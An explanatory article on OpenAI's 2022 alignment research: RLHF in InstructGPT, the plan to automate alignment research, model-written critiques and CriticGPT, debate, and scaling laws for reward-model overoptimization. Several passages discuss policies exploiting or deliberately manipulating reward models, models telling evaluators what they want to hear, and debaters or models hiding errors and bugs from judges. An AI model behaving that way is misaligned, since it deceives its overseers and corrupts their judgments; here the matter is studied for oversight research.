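# OpenAI's alignment team in 2022: its plan, its research and its critics

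## What did OpenAI's alignment team propose in 2022?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2022 the alignment team at OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, published a plan for aligning systems far more capable than any that existed then. The team would train models on people's judgments of their outputs, train models to help people make those judgments, and eventually hand most alignment research over to AI systems. Two OpenAI papers that year tested parts of this plan. A June paper studied whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws. In October, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what goes wrong when training optimizes too strongly for a learned substitute for human judgment.

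### The problem and the team

In the essay *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, who led the team with Ryan Lowe, separates two reasons an AI system might fail at a task. It may lack the ability, which is a capability problem, or have the ability and still not do the task, which is an alignment problem. The two can look the same from outside. A customer service agent who does not answer a question may not know the answer, or may have orders to withhold it.

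Language models in 2022 already failed in the second way. Users have explicit intentions, such as getting a summary of a text, and many implicit ones, such as not getting invented facts or harmful advice. Leike regarded these failures as a good testing ground, but he was most interested in the future problem of aligning a system on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. As AI progresses, models can do more tasks, but the range of tasks that people understand stays the same.

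Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he worked partly on learning from human feedback, according to the podcast interview AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team he joined was small, and an outside post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, put the group working on scalable alignment in particular at about seven people. The team's main product of early 2022 was InstructGPT, a family of models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022)

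describes it as a joint project of the alignment team. Twenty people wrote that paper, two of whom had already left for other organizations.

The team's work was also part of OpenAI's business. Much of its training data came from customers' prompts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default on the API, which outside developers use to access the company's models. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product.

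### How human feedback trains a model

InstructGPT was built on GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word of text from the internet rather than to do what a user asks. When given a request in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 wrote more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

The difference came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

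With these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It stands in for the human judge. Training adjusts its scores until the difference between two of them predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an output that leads by one point has a chance of about 73%. The human judgments behind the scores were noisy, since two contractors agreed on which output was better only about 73% of the time.

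The last step trained the policy, the model that produces the outputs. It answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers likelier. No person rated anything at this stage. To keep the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned by imitation. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximize was:

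r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the imitation-trained model would have given it, and β controls the size of the penalty for drifting from that model. An answer that training has made 20 times more likely loses about 3β from its score.

In April 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explained a simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This needs no further training, but each reply takes more computing. It can rival reinforcement learning. In an earlier OpenAI project on question answering, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning won only 58% of its comparisons with the original model.

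InstructGPT's gains were large for the time. Contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

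The training required few resources. Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second). People provided about 20,000 hours of feedback.

The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests. The team called this loss an alignment tax and mostly removed it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. InstructGPT showed no improvement on tests of social bias. It also accepted false premises. For example, it explained why people might eat socks after meditating. It followed harmful instructions in most cases, because the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first during training. It learned the preferences of a particular group of contractors, mostly English speakers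 in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers.

### A "minimal viable product"

RLHF works where people can judge the outputs. In a March 2022 essay, Leike proposed what to do where they can't. He shared it on a forum for alignment researchers as *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already used the term in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for an alignment method that would be good enough in practice without solving every safety problem. In 2022 Leike used it more narrowly, for an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors.

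The argument was that people can solve only a small fraction of all problems, and a permanent solution to alignment may not be among the ones they can solve. Building a system that helps with alignment research is a more modest goal. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, but it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, so he asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. His team also had more projects than people to pursue them. With automation, an organization could make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

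Much of the plan depends on judging a proposal being easier than inventing one, which commenters on the forum disputed. Leike and colleagues had stated this assumption in 2018 and supported it with a comparison from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where a bare answer is no easier to check than to produce, and suggested that also asking for an explanation would restore the advantage. Leike's 2022 essay added that if people cannot recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI help, good proposals from human researchers will have trouble getting adopted too.

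According to Leike, the main drawback was that a system that speeds up alignment research could easily speed up other machine learning research even more, because the day-to-day work is similar. He thought AI would probably automate machine learning research anyway, so such a project might not change the overall pace.

### The plan of August 2022

On August 24, 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published the full plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. The plan was for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. They wanted to push existing alignment techniques as far as possible and document where those techniques failed. They believed this could probably produce a system aligned enough to advance alignment research substantially, even without fundamentally new ideas. They considered the question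 of whose values an AI system should follow important but outside the scope of the post.

The plan had three "pillars", the first of which was training models with human feedback, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. The team did not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be sufficient for AGI, because so far the models were not smarter than the people checking their work, and most of what customers asked of the API was easy to check. They still valued RLHF as a component of more ambitious methods. They also valued the API because it exposed problems they had not anticipated. Some customers, for example, found InstructGPT markedly less creative than the original models, a difference that had not shown up in any public benchmark.

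The second pillar, AI help with evaluation, was meant for tasks that people cannot judge well alone, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model trained on the judgments of people who miss flaws may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Of several proposed remedies, the team chose to build mainly on recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues had described in 2018. Developers train a first assistant on tasks that people can judge alone. That assistant then helps people judge a second model on a harder task, the second model helps them judge a third, and so on. To train a model that writes research papers, for instance, developers would first train assistants that check whether the experiments were sound and whether the results were new.

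The team had tried a version of this on novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, cut each book into passages short enough for a person to read and judge, and trained a model to summarize them. The model then joined its summaries of neighboring passages and summarized those, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, a contractor could judge the new summary against the shorter ones beneath it without having read the book. Each piece of feedback would have cost more than 50 times as much if contractors had needed to read every book in full. The summaries were sensible but often missed important details, and about 5% of them were as good as summaries written by people.

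Book summaries suit the method unusually well, because the same simple rule divides every book and each subtask is also a summary. Leike and colleagues had pointed to two difficulties in the general case. First, if the assistants' checks leave out some aspect of the task, nothing constrains how the next model handles it. Second, they did not know whether one assistant's errors would grow or shrink as they passed up the chain.

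The August post gave further examples of the second pillar. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a model trained to browse the web and quote its sources, so that people could check its facts without doing their own research. Another model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, which helped people find 50% more flaws in them on average. OpenAI was also preparing a set of coding tasks that would be very hard for people to evaluate without help.

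The third pillar was to have AI systems do alignment research, which made the idea in Leike's essay the team's policy. The team knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. They proposed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work, until AI systems did almost all of the thinking the research required.

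The plan assumed that a model would need human-level ability only in the fields that alignment research draws on. The team expected such a model to be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people. It also considered language models a good starting point, because they have absorbed a great deal about human values from the internet and, in their basic form, are not independent agents with their own goals. Much of the research consists of writing text and code, which a model can do without unrestricted internet access. The team repeated its claim that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. It did not claim that the models of 2022 were good enough, or know when later ones would be, but it planned to give outside alignment researchers access to the first useful one.

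The authors ended with five limitations of their approach:

- It puts too little emphasis on robustness (keeping a model's behavior reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). OpenAI was underinvesting in both.
- AI assistance with evaluation could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning the models of 2022. The authors expected a fairly continuous transition, but a sharp break could leave most of the lessons from InstructGPT without direct use.
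- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with designing a good training signal, although the authors thought that such a signal would be necessary all the same.
- A model that can meaningfully speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than AGI. If even the least capable useful model is too dangerous without proper alignment, OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

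## Do model-written critiques help people judge a model's work?

The second pillar of OpenAI's plan depended on AI assistants that help people judge a model's work better. The team tested one such assistant in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, June 2022), training a model to point out flaws in an answer and measuring how many flaws people found with and without it. The method relies on critiques being easier to check than to come up with. A programmer who would have missed a bug can often confirm it once someone points to the line.

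### One model that answers, criticizes and revises

The task was topic-based summarization, in which the model summarizes what a passage says about one topic rather than the whole passage. OpenAI's contractors, called labelers, wrote more than 6,000 such questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The team then trained one model to imitate people at several jobs:

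- writing an answer
- predicting whether an answer has any flaws
- writing a critique of an answer
- predicting whether a critique is valid and helpful
- rewriting an answer, with or without a critique to work from

They trained a single model on all of these so that the critic would have no less knowledge than the writer. The model should then be able to detect any mistake as a critic that it could detect as a writer.

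One of the paper's examples is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself instead of giving orders. The last line reveals him to be "Minecraft Steve", a video game character. Asked to summarize the setting, the model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom and added some largely irrelevant remarks about the king and the narrator. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The rewritten answer placed the story in "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft", but kept the irrelevant remarks because the critique had not mentioned them.

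### The experiment

The main experiment used passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers who had not seen the passage then listed as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. A different labeler handled each of the six combinations of summary type and assistance.

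With help, labelers found about 50% more flaws. The table gives the more specific results from Saunders and colleagues.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
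| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

A longer list of flaws could mean only that labelers accepted whatever the model suggested. The planted flaws are the best check on this, because the person who wrote the misleading summary knew what was wrong with it. The rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two thirds, although the paper's summary of its results gives it as 50%. The same writers also judged whether the other critiques were valid, and the share they judged valid barely changed. Since labelers listed more critiques in total, the number of invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

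Paul Christiano, who used to work with the team, gives an example in a forum post also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The question was what happened to a character named Yafa in the winter of 1990, and in the misleading summary, soldiers came to take her mother. The model correctly replied that they took her father. A labeler working alone also caught this error. Christiano thought the paper was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting. He called it a "promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration.

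The model's critiques had little effect on how long labelers took. In an earlier trial, labelers spent about 6.3 minutes on a summary with or without critiques, but listed an average of 1.31 flaws when shown eight critiques, compared with 0.74 when shown none. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions. Labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The model's critiques were still less helpful on average than those written by people.

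Another trial was closer to RLHF because it asked labelers which of two answers was better. The team treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques helped only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance. The team dropped this design because it needed too much labeling to show an effect. The paper shows that critiques help people find flaws, but not that they improve the comparisons used to train a reward model.

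Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. They could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, which small models could not. It was less clear how much the critiques themselves helped, because a large model did about as well or better when it rewrote its summary eight times without any critique and kept the version it rated least likely to be flawed.

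### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to state the flaw so that a person can check it. The difference between these abilities is the discriminator-critique gap. To measure it, Saunders and colleagues compared the quality of the answers that each ability leads to:

1. For the generator, the model writes one answer. Its average quality is the baseline.
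2. For the discriminator, the model writes two answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The experimenters keep the one with the lower estimate.
3. For critiques, the model writes a critique of each of the two answers. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the experimenters keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

Suppose one of two summaries leaves out the end of a story. The discriminator may correctly rate that summary as more likely to be flawed. But if the model's critique of it mentions only a misspelled name, while its critique of the better summary points out a small but real omission, the person will keep the worse summary. When this happens often, the discriminator's choices are better than the choices people make using the critiques, and the gap is positive.

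The possible differences are small. Even a perfect judge's choice between two answers beats the first answer only 75% of the time, because half the time the first answer is already the better one, and the resulting tie counts as half a win.

The team measured the gap on summaries and on puzzles that a program can check. It was positive for summarization and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver makes each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. A negative gap does not necessarily mean that a model explains more than it can detect, because the critique method gives the model help that the discriminator doesn't get. A person, or a program standing in for one, throws out the invalid critiques, so the model can guess and have its guesses corrected.

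In summarization, the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them stayed about the same as models grew. People with AI help will still not penalize flaws that the assistant detects but cannot explain, so training may favor answers that contain them. Making the model more capable would not solve this if the gap remained. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) called reducing the gap an important priority for the team's research.

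Leike was fairly reassured. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) he called the gap "surprisingly small". Since the paper, the team had struggled to find a clear example of the problem, in toy tasks or in coding tasks built for the purpose. If getting models to reveal what they know were a large problem, he asked, why was it so hard to demonstrate? He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

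The measurement can mislead in both directions. A discriminator might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor, which would widen the gap even when there is no specific flaw to report. But the discriminator learned from labelers' judgments, so it will not learn to flag a kind of flaw that labelers never notice, even if the model has the relevant knowledge. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence about the flaws that people are worst at finding, where the method is most needed.

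### From summaries to code

Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that summaries were not hard to judge, since a labeler needed at most about ten minutes. They also had no objective way to establish which summaries or critiques were good. When labelers compared two critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. The model had learned only by imitating people's critiques, not through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show what happens when training rewards a critic for impressing its judges.

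Two years later OpenAI addressed parts of all three limits with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could tell which had found the bug because they knew where it was. McAleese and colleagues used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

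CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code on their own. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the model's critiques of this code to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues claimed only that the model beat a representative sample of the people who produced OpenAI's training data, not the best human reviewers.

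Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that another contractor preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. But the human-AI teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. People contributed mainly by filtering, often deleting the model's comments and less often adding their own. The teams' reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's, but more than reviews by unassisted people.

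OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. Picking out those answers is useful in itself, but the figures don't show how much reading the critique helped.

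McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings writes better code, which was the purpose of the method. They assumed it would, and noted that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the ratings. The code samples were short, and a reviewer could point to each bug in one place. The researchers also studied only the first step of recursive reward modeling and did not know whether critiques could support further steps.

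Tests on harder material need examples whose errors experts have already located. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five datasets for this purpose, in medicine, mathematics and other fields. They contain long solutions that experts have verified and flawed solutions with the errors marked.

### Errors that nobody can locate

The bugs CriticGPT looked for were in specific places, but some wrong arguments may have errors that a critic can't locate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described finding this problem while testing debate, a related method in which two debaters argue opposite sides before a judge. With people in all the roles, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

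*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an idealized version. A debater divides a question into many smaller ones and answers them all. Exactly one answer is wrong, but neither debater could feasibly compute which one. If there are 100 answers, the opponent can only say that each is 99% likely to be right. The conclusion is still wrong, but the opponent can't show the judge a specific error. A critic in this position would have a large discriminator-critique gap.

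Leike discussed a simpler example, the claim that a large number is prime. Statistical tests can establish this with near certainty, but refuting a false claim in a debate would require finding a divisor, which can be far harder. He replied that people can learn how the tests work and accept their results as evidence. He agreed that recursive reward modeling will not work well on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

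Explaining the test works for prime numbers, but not for a long argument whose author has deliberately hidden an error. The 2025 paper partly solves this problem. The opposing debater gives a probability for each smaller question instead of having to solve it, and the rules limit how much the first debater can gain from hiding an error. This is a mathematical result about idealized debaters, so it doesn't show how well people and real models could follow the procedure.

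### Knowledge that a model cannot put into words

Even an honest model might know something it cannot explain. Getting it to reveal such knowledge is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. In one of their scenarios, an AI system predicts biological processes very accurately but cannot explain them to people. If it designed a drug, people could check the drug's safety only through human trials, which would miss side effects that take many years to appear. The method that Saunders and colleagues used assumes that a model can explain what is wrong, and they thought that cases where it cannot might be a core difficulty of alignment.

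Leike's answer, in his December essay, was to reject whatever the model cannot support. If a model writes code that relies on an unexplained intuition that some number is prime, an assistant can point out the missing evidence and the developers can discard the code, whether the intuition was right or the model was trying to sneak in a bug. They would lose good work this way and may have to use slower methods or do the job themselves. Leike thought this drawback might be substantial in general but tolerable in alignment research, where the system does not have to compete in a market. He also hoped that interpretability tools would give more direct access to what a model knows.

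This rule protects against unsupported claims as long as people can recognize missing evidence. It does not help when the evidence looks complete but the model has detected a flaw it cannot describe. Leike expected the gap measurements to reveal such cases if they were common, but the measurements have the blind spot described above.

### Can people divide hard problems at all?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted a more basic assumption, that people are good at splitting hard intellectual problems into parts that others can solve separately. In December 2022, replying to Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, he gave his "Rant on Problem Factorization" as his response to the part of OpenAI's plan that involves debate and similar methods. The essay, which he described as deliberately one-sided, argues that people are bad at this kind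 of splitting and that companies mostly fail at it despite strong incentives to do it well.

Wentworth's experimental evidence came from Ought, a research organization. Participants took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each and left notes for the next person in a shared document. According to a participant he spoke to, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually someone would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone. Another person familiar with the experiment thought the result was weak evidence either way, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the failure.

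Wentworth's other example is closer to a person working with an AI critic. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expected the pair to write a worse contract than a business owner who was also a legal expert, because each would fail to convey much of what they know to the other. Critiques likewise have to convey a model's knowledge to a person. CriticGPT shows that they can convey some of it, at least for errors that can be explained in a short comment.

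Other researchers on the forum replied that copies of one AI system would have fewer conflicting interests than employees do. They added that developers could work out a careful procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted the second point, but said that if so much depended on the procedure, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now.

Leike distinguished recursive reward modeling from the methods Wentworth mainly had in mind, which build an answer from many small contributions. In recursive reward modeling, one model can do the whole task, and assistants divide up only the checking. The creative work doesn't have to be split, but the checks can still miss something. In the earlier example of research papers, the assistants that check the experiments and the novelty could both approve a paper that addresses the wrong question.

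## How far can a reward model be optimized before it misleads?

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both search for outputs that a reward model scores highly. The reward model was trained on a limited set of human comparisons, so some of its high scores are mistakes, and a long enough search will find them. At first the outputs improve along with their scores, but past some point their quality falls while the scores keep rising. This is called overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In October 2022 Gao and colleagues measured where quality peaks and how the peak depends on the models and the data.

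### A model in place of human judges

To find the peak, researchers need to know the true quality of outputs at many stages of optimization. The differences are small, so measuring them would take many paid human comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth.

The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the team used the gold model's scores to label the better answer in each pair. They set aside a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy is an imperfect copy of the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment. The team optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

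One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model also rated it well, at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the pattern is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

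### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The KL divergence between the new policy π and the original π₀ is the average of the logarithm in InstructGPT's drift penalty, taken over the answers the new policy gives:

KL = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], for answers y drawn from π

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical, and is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For small changes in a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as their measure of distance.

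For best-of-n sampling they calculated the divergence directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of n answers makes the very best ones up to n times more likely, which accounts for log n. The formula subtracts just under one nat because the winner usually falls a little short of the best possible answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this widely used formula is an upper limit on the divergence. It is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice. For a model with only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

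### The two laws

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold score R for each method, counting from zero for the original policy:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first and b sets how fast the improvement wears off.

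For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b). At twice that distance, d = a/b, the gold score has lost its entire gain. The table shows an example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are illustrative values, not measurements from the paper.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL in nats | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
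| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, a developer who sampled 1,000 answers instead of 147 would get a slightly worse result from nearly seven times as many answers.

The reinforcement learning law peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The law can't be exactly right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The team kept it because an alternative without this problem made worse predictions at larger distances.

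The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law using data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new scores followed the law. For reinforcement learning, they had already seen the full curves, so they could only fit the formula to the early part and check it against the rest, which is a weaker test.

### What shifts the peak

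Larger proxies could be optimized further before quality declined. In reinforcement learning, this was because b fell steadily as proxies grew, while a stayed nearly the same. Both constants also changed smoothly with proxy size in best-of-n sampling. Developers can therefore use small reward models to estimate how far they can optimize a larger one.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold. That contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the team thought it might be specific to this setup.

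Policy size mattered less than the team expected. The team compared only two policies, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. Both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, though one might expect the larger policy to find the proxy's mistakes sooner.

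In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty, which InstructGPT used to limit drift, acted like stopping the training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a penalty for moving away from the original model can fail altogether. If very large errors in the reward are rare enough, a policy under a weak penalty can still become much more useful. If they are more common, a policy can collect enormous mistaken rewards from a few answers while staying close to the original model and becoming no more useful. Very large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models the researchers examined, but they expected that this might not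 be true of future sources of reward.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling does to produce the same improvement or the same damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

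### Why high scores stop meaning high quality

Gao and colleagues explained a and b with a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals true quality plus random noise. Choosing high scores then partly means choosing lucky noise. If both follow a bell curve, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is:

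variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the noise in the proxy's score varies as much as the true quality, half of any gain in that score is real. Quality rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising, so this effect cannot make quality peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues associate the effect with the coefficient a, because a is smaller than the rate at which the proxy's own score rises.

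They attribute the decline, and therefore most of b, to the extremal kind, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. OpenAI had seen InstructGPT-style policies do this in other experiments. If this explanation is right, b is smaller for larger proxies because they handle unfamiliar answers better.

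A policy might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. The models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and the paper warns that its scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

### Fresh feedback

If the decline comes from unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, that a and b stay the same in each round, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is:

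R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The k rounds add b d log k to the gold score, with each round adding less than the one before. This offsets part of the decline but leaves the coefficient a unchanged, so it doesn't remove the effect of noise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies and policies. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but most methods stopped improving much after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every version they tried. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover after learning to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

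### What later work kept and revised

By 2024 many developers had stopped training a separate reward model and instead used methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy directly on people's comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods also lead to over-optimization. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the limits on KL divergence were loose, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data.

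The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fit these results well, although a formula shaped like the best-of-n law fit about equally well. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest deteriorated least. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, policy size had hardly mattered. The difference makes sense if one network serves as both policy and reward model in these newer methods, since larger reward models were also more resistant to overoptimization in 2022.

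Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Where M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min{log M, K})

The reasoning starts from the fact that the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average when n is large. For best-of-n sampling, log n is close to the KL divergence, so the gain rises with the square root of KL, as Gao and colleagues had observed for the early part of their curves. But M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and no method can reliably pick out a good answer from among those it has no data on. The amount of data therefore also limits the gain, and this limit grows roughly with the square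 root of log M. Once data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Developers should let KL divergence grow in proportion to log M, since going further risks overoptimization.

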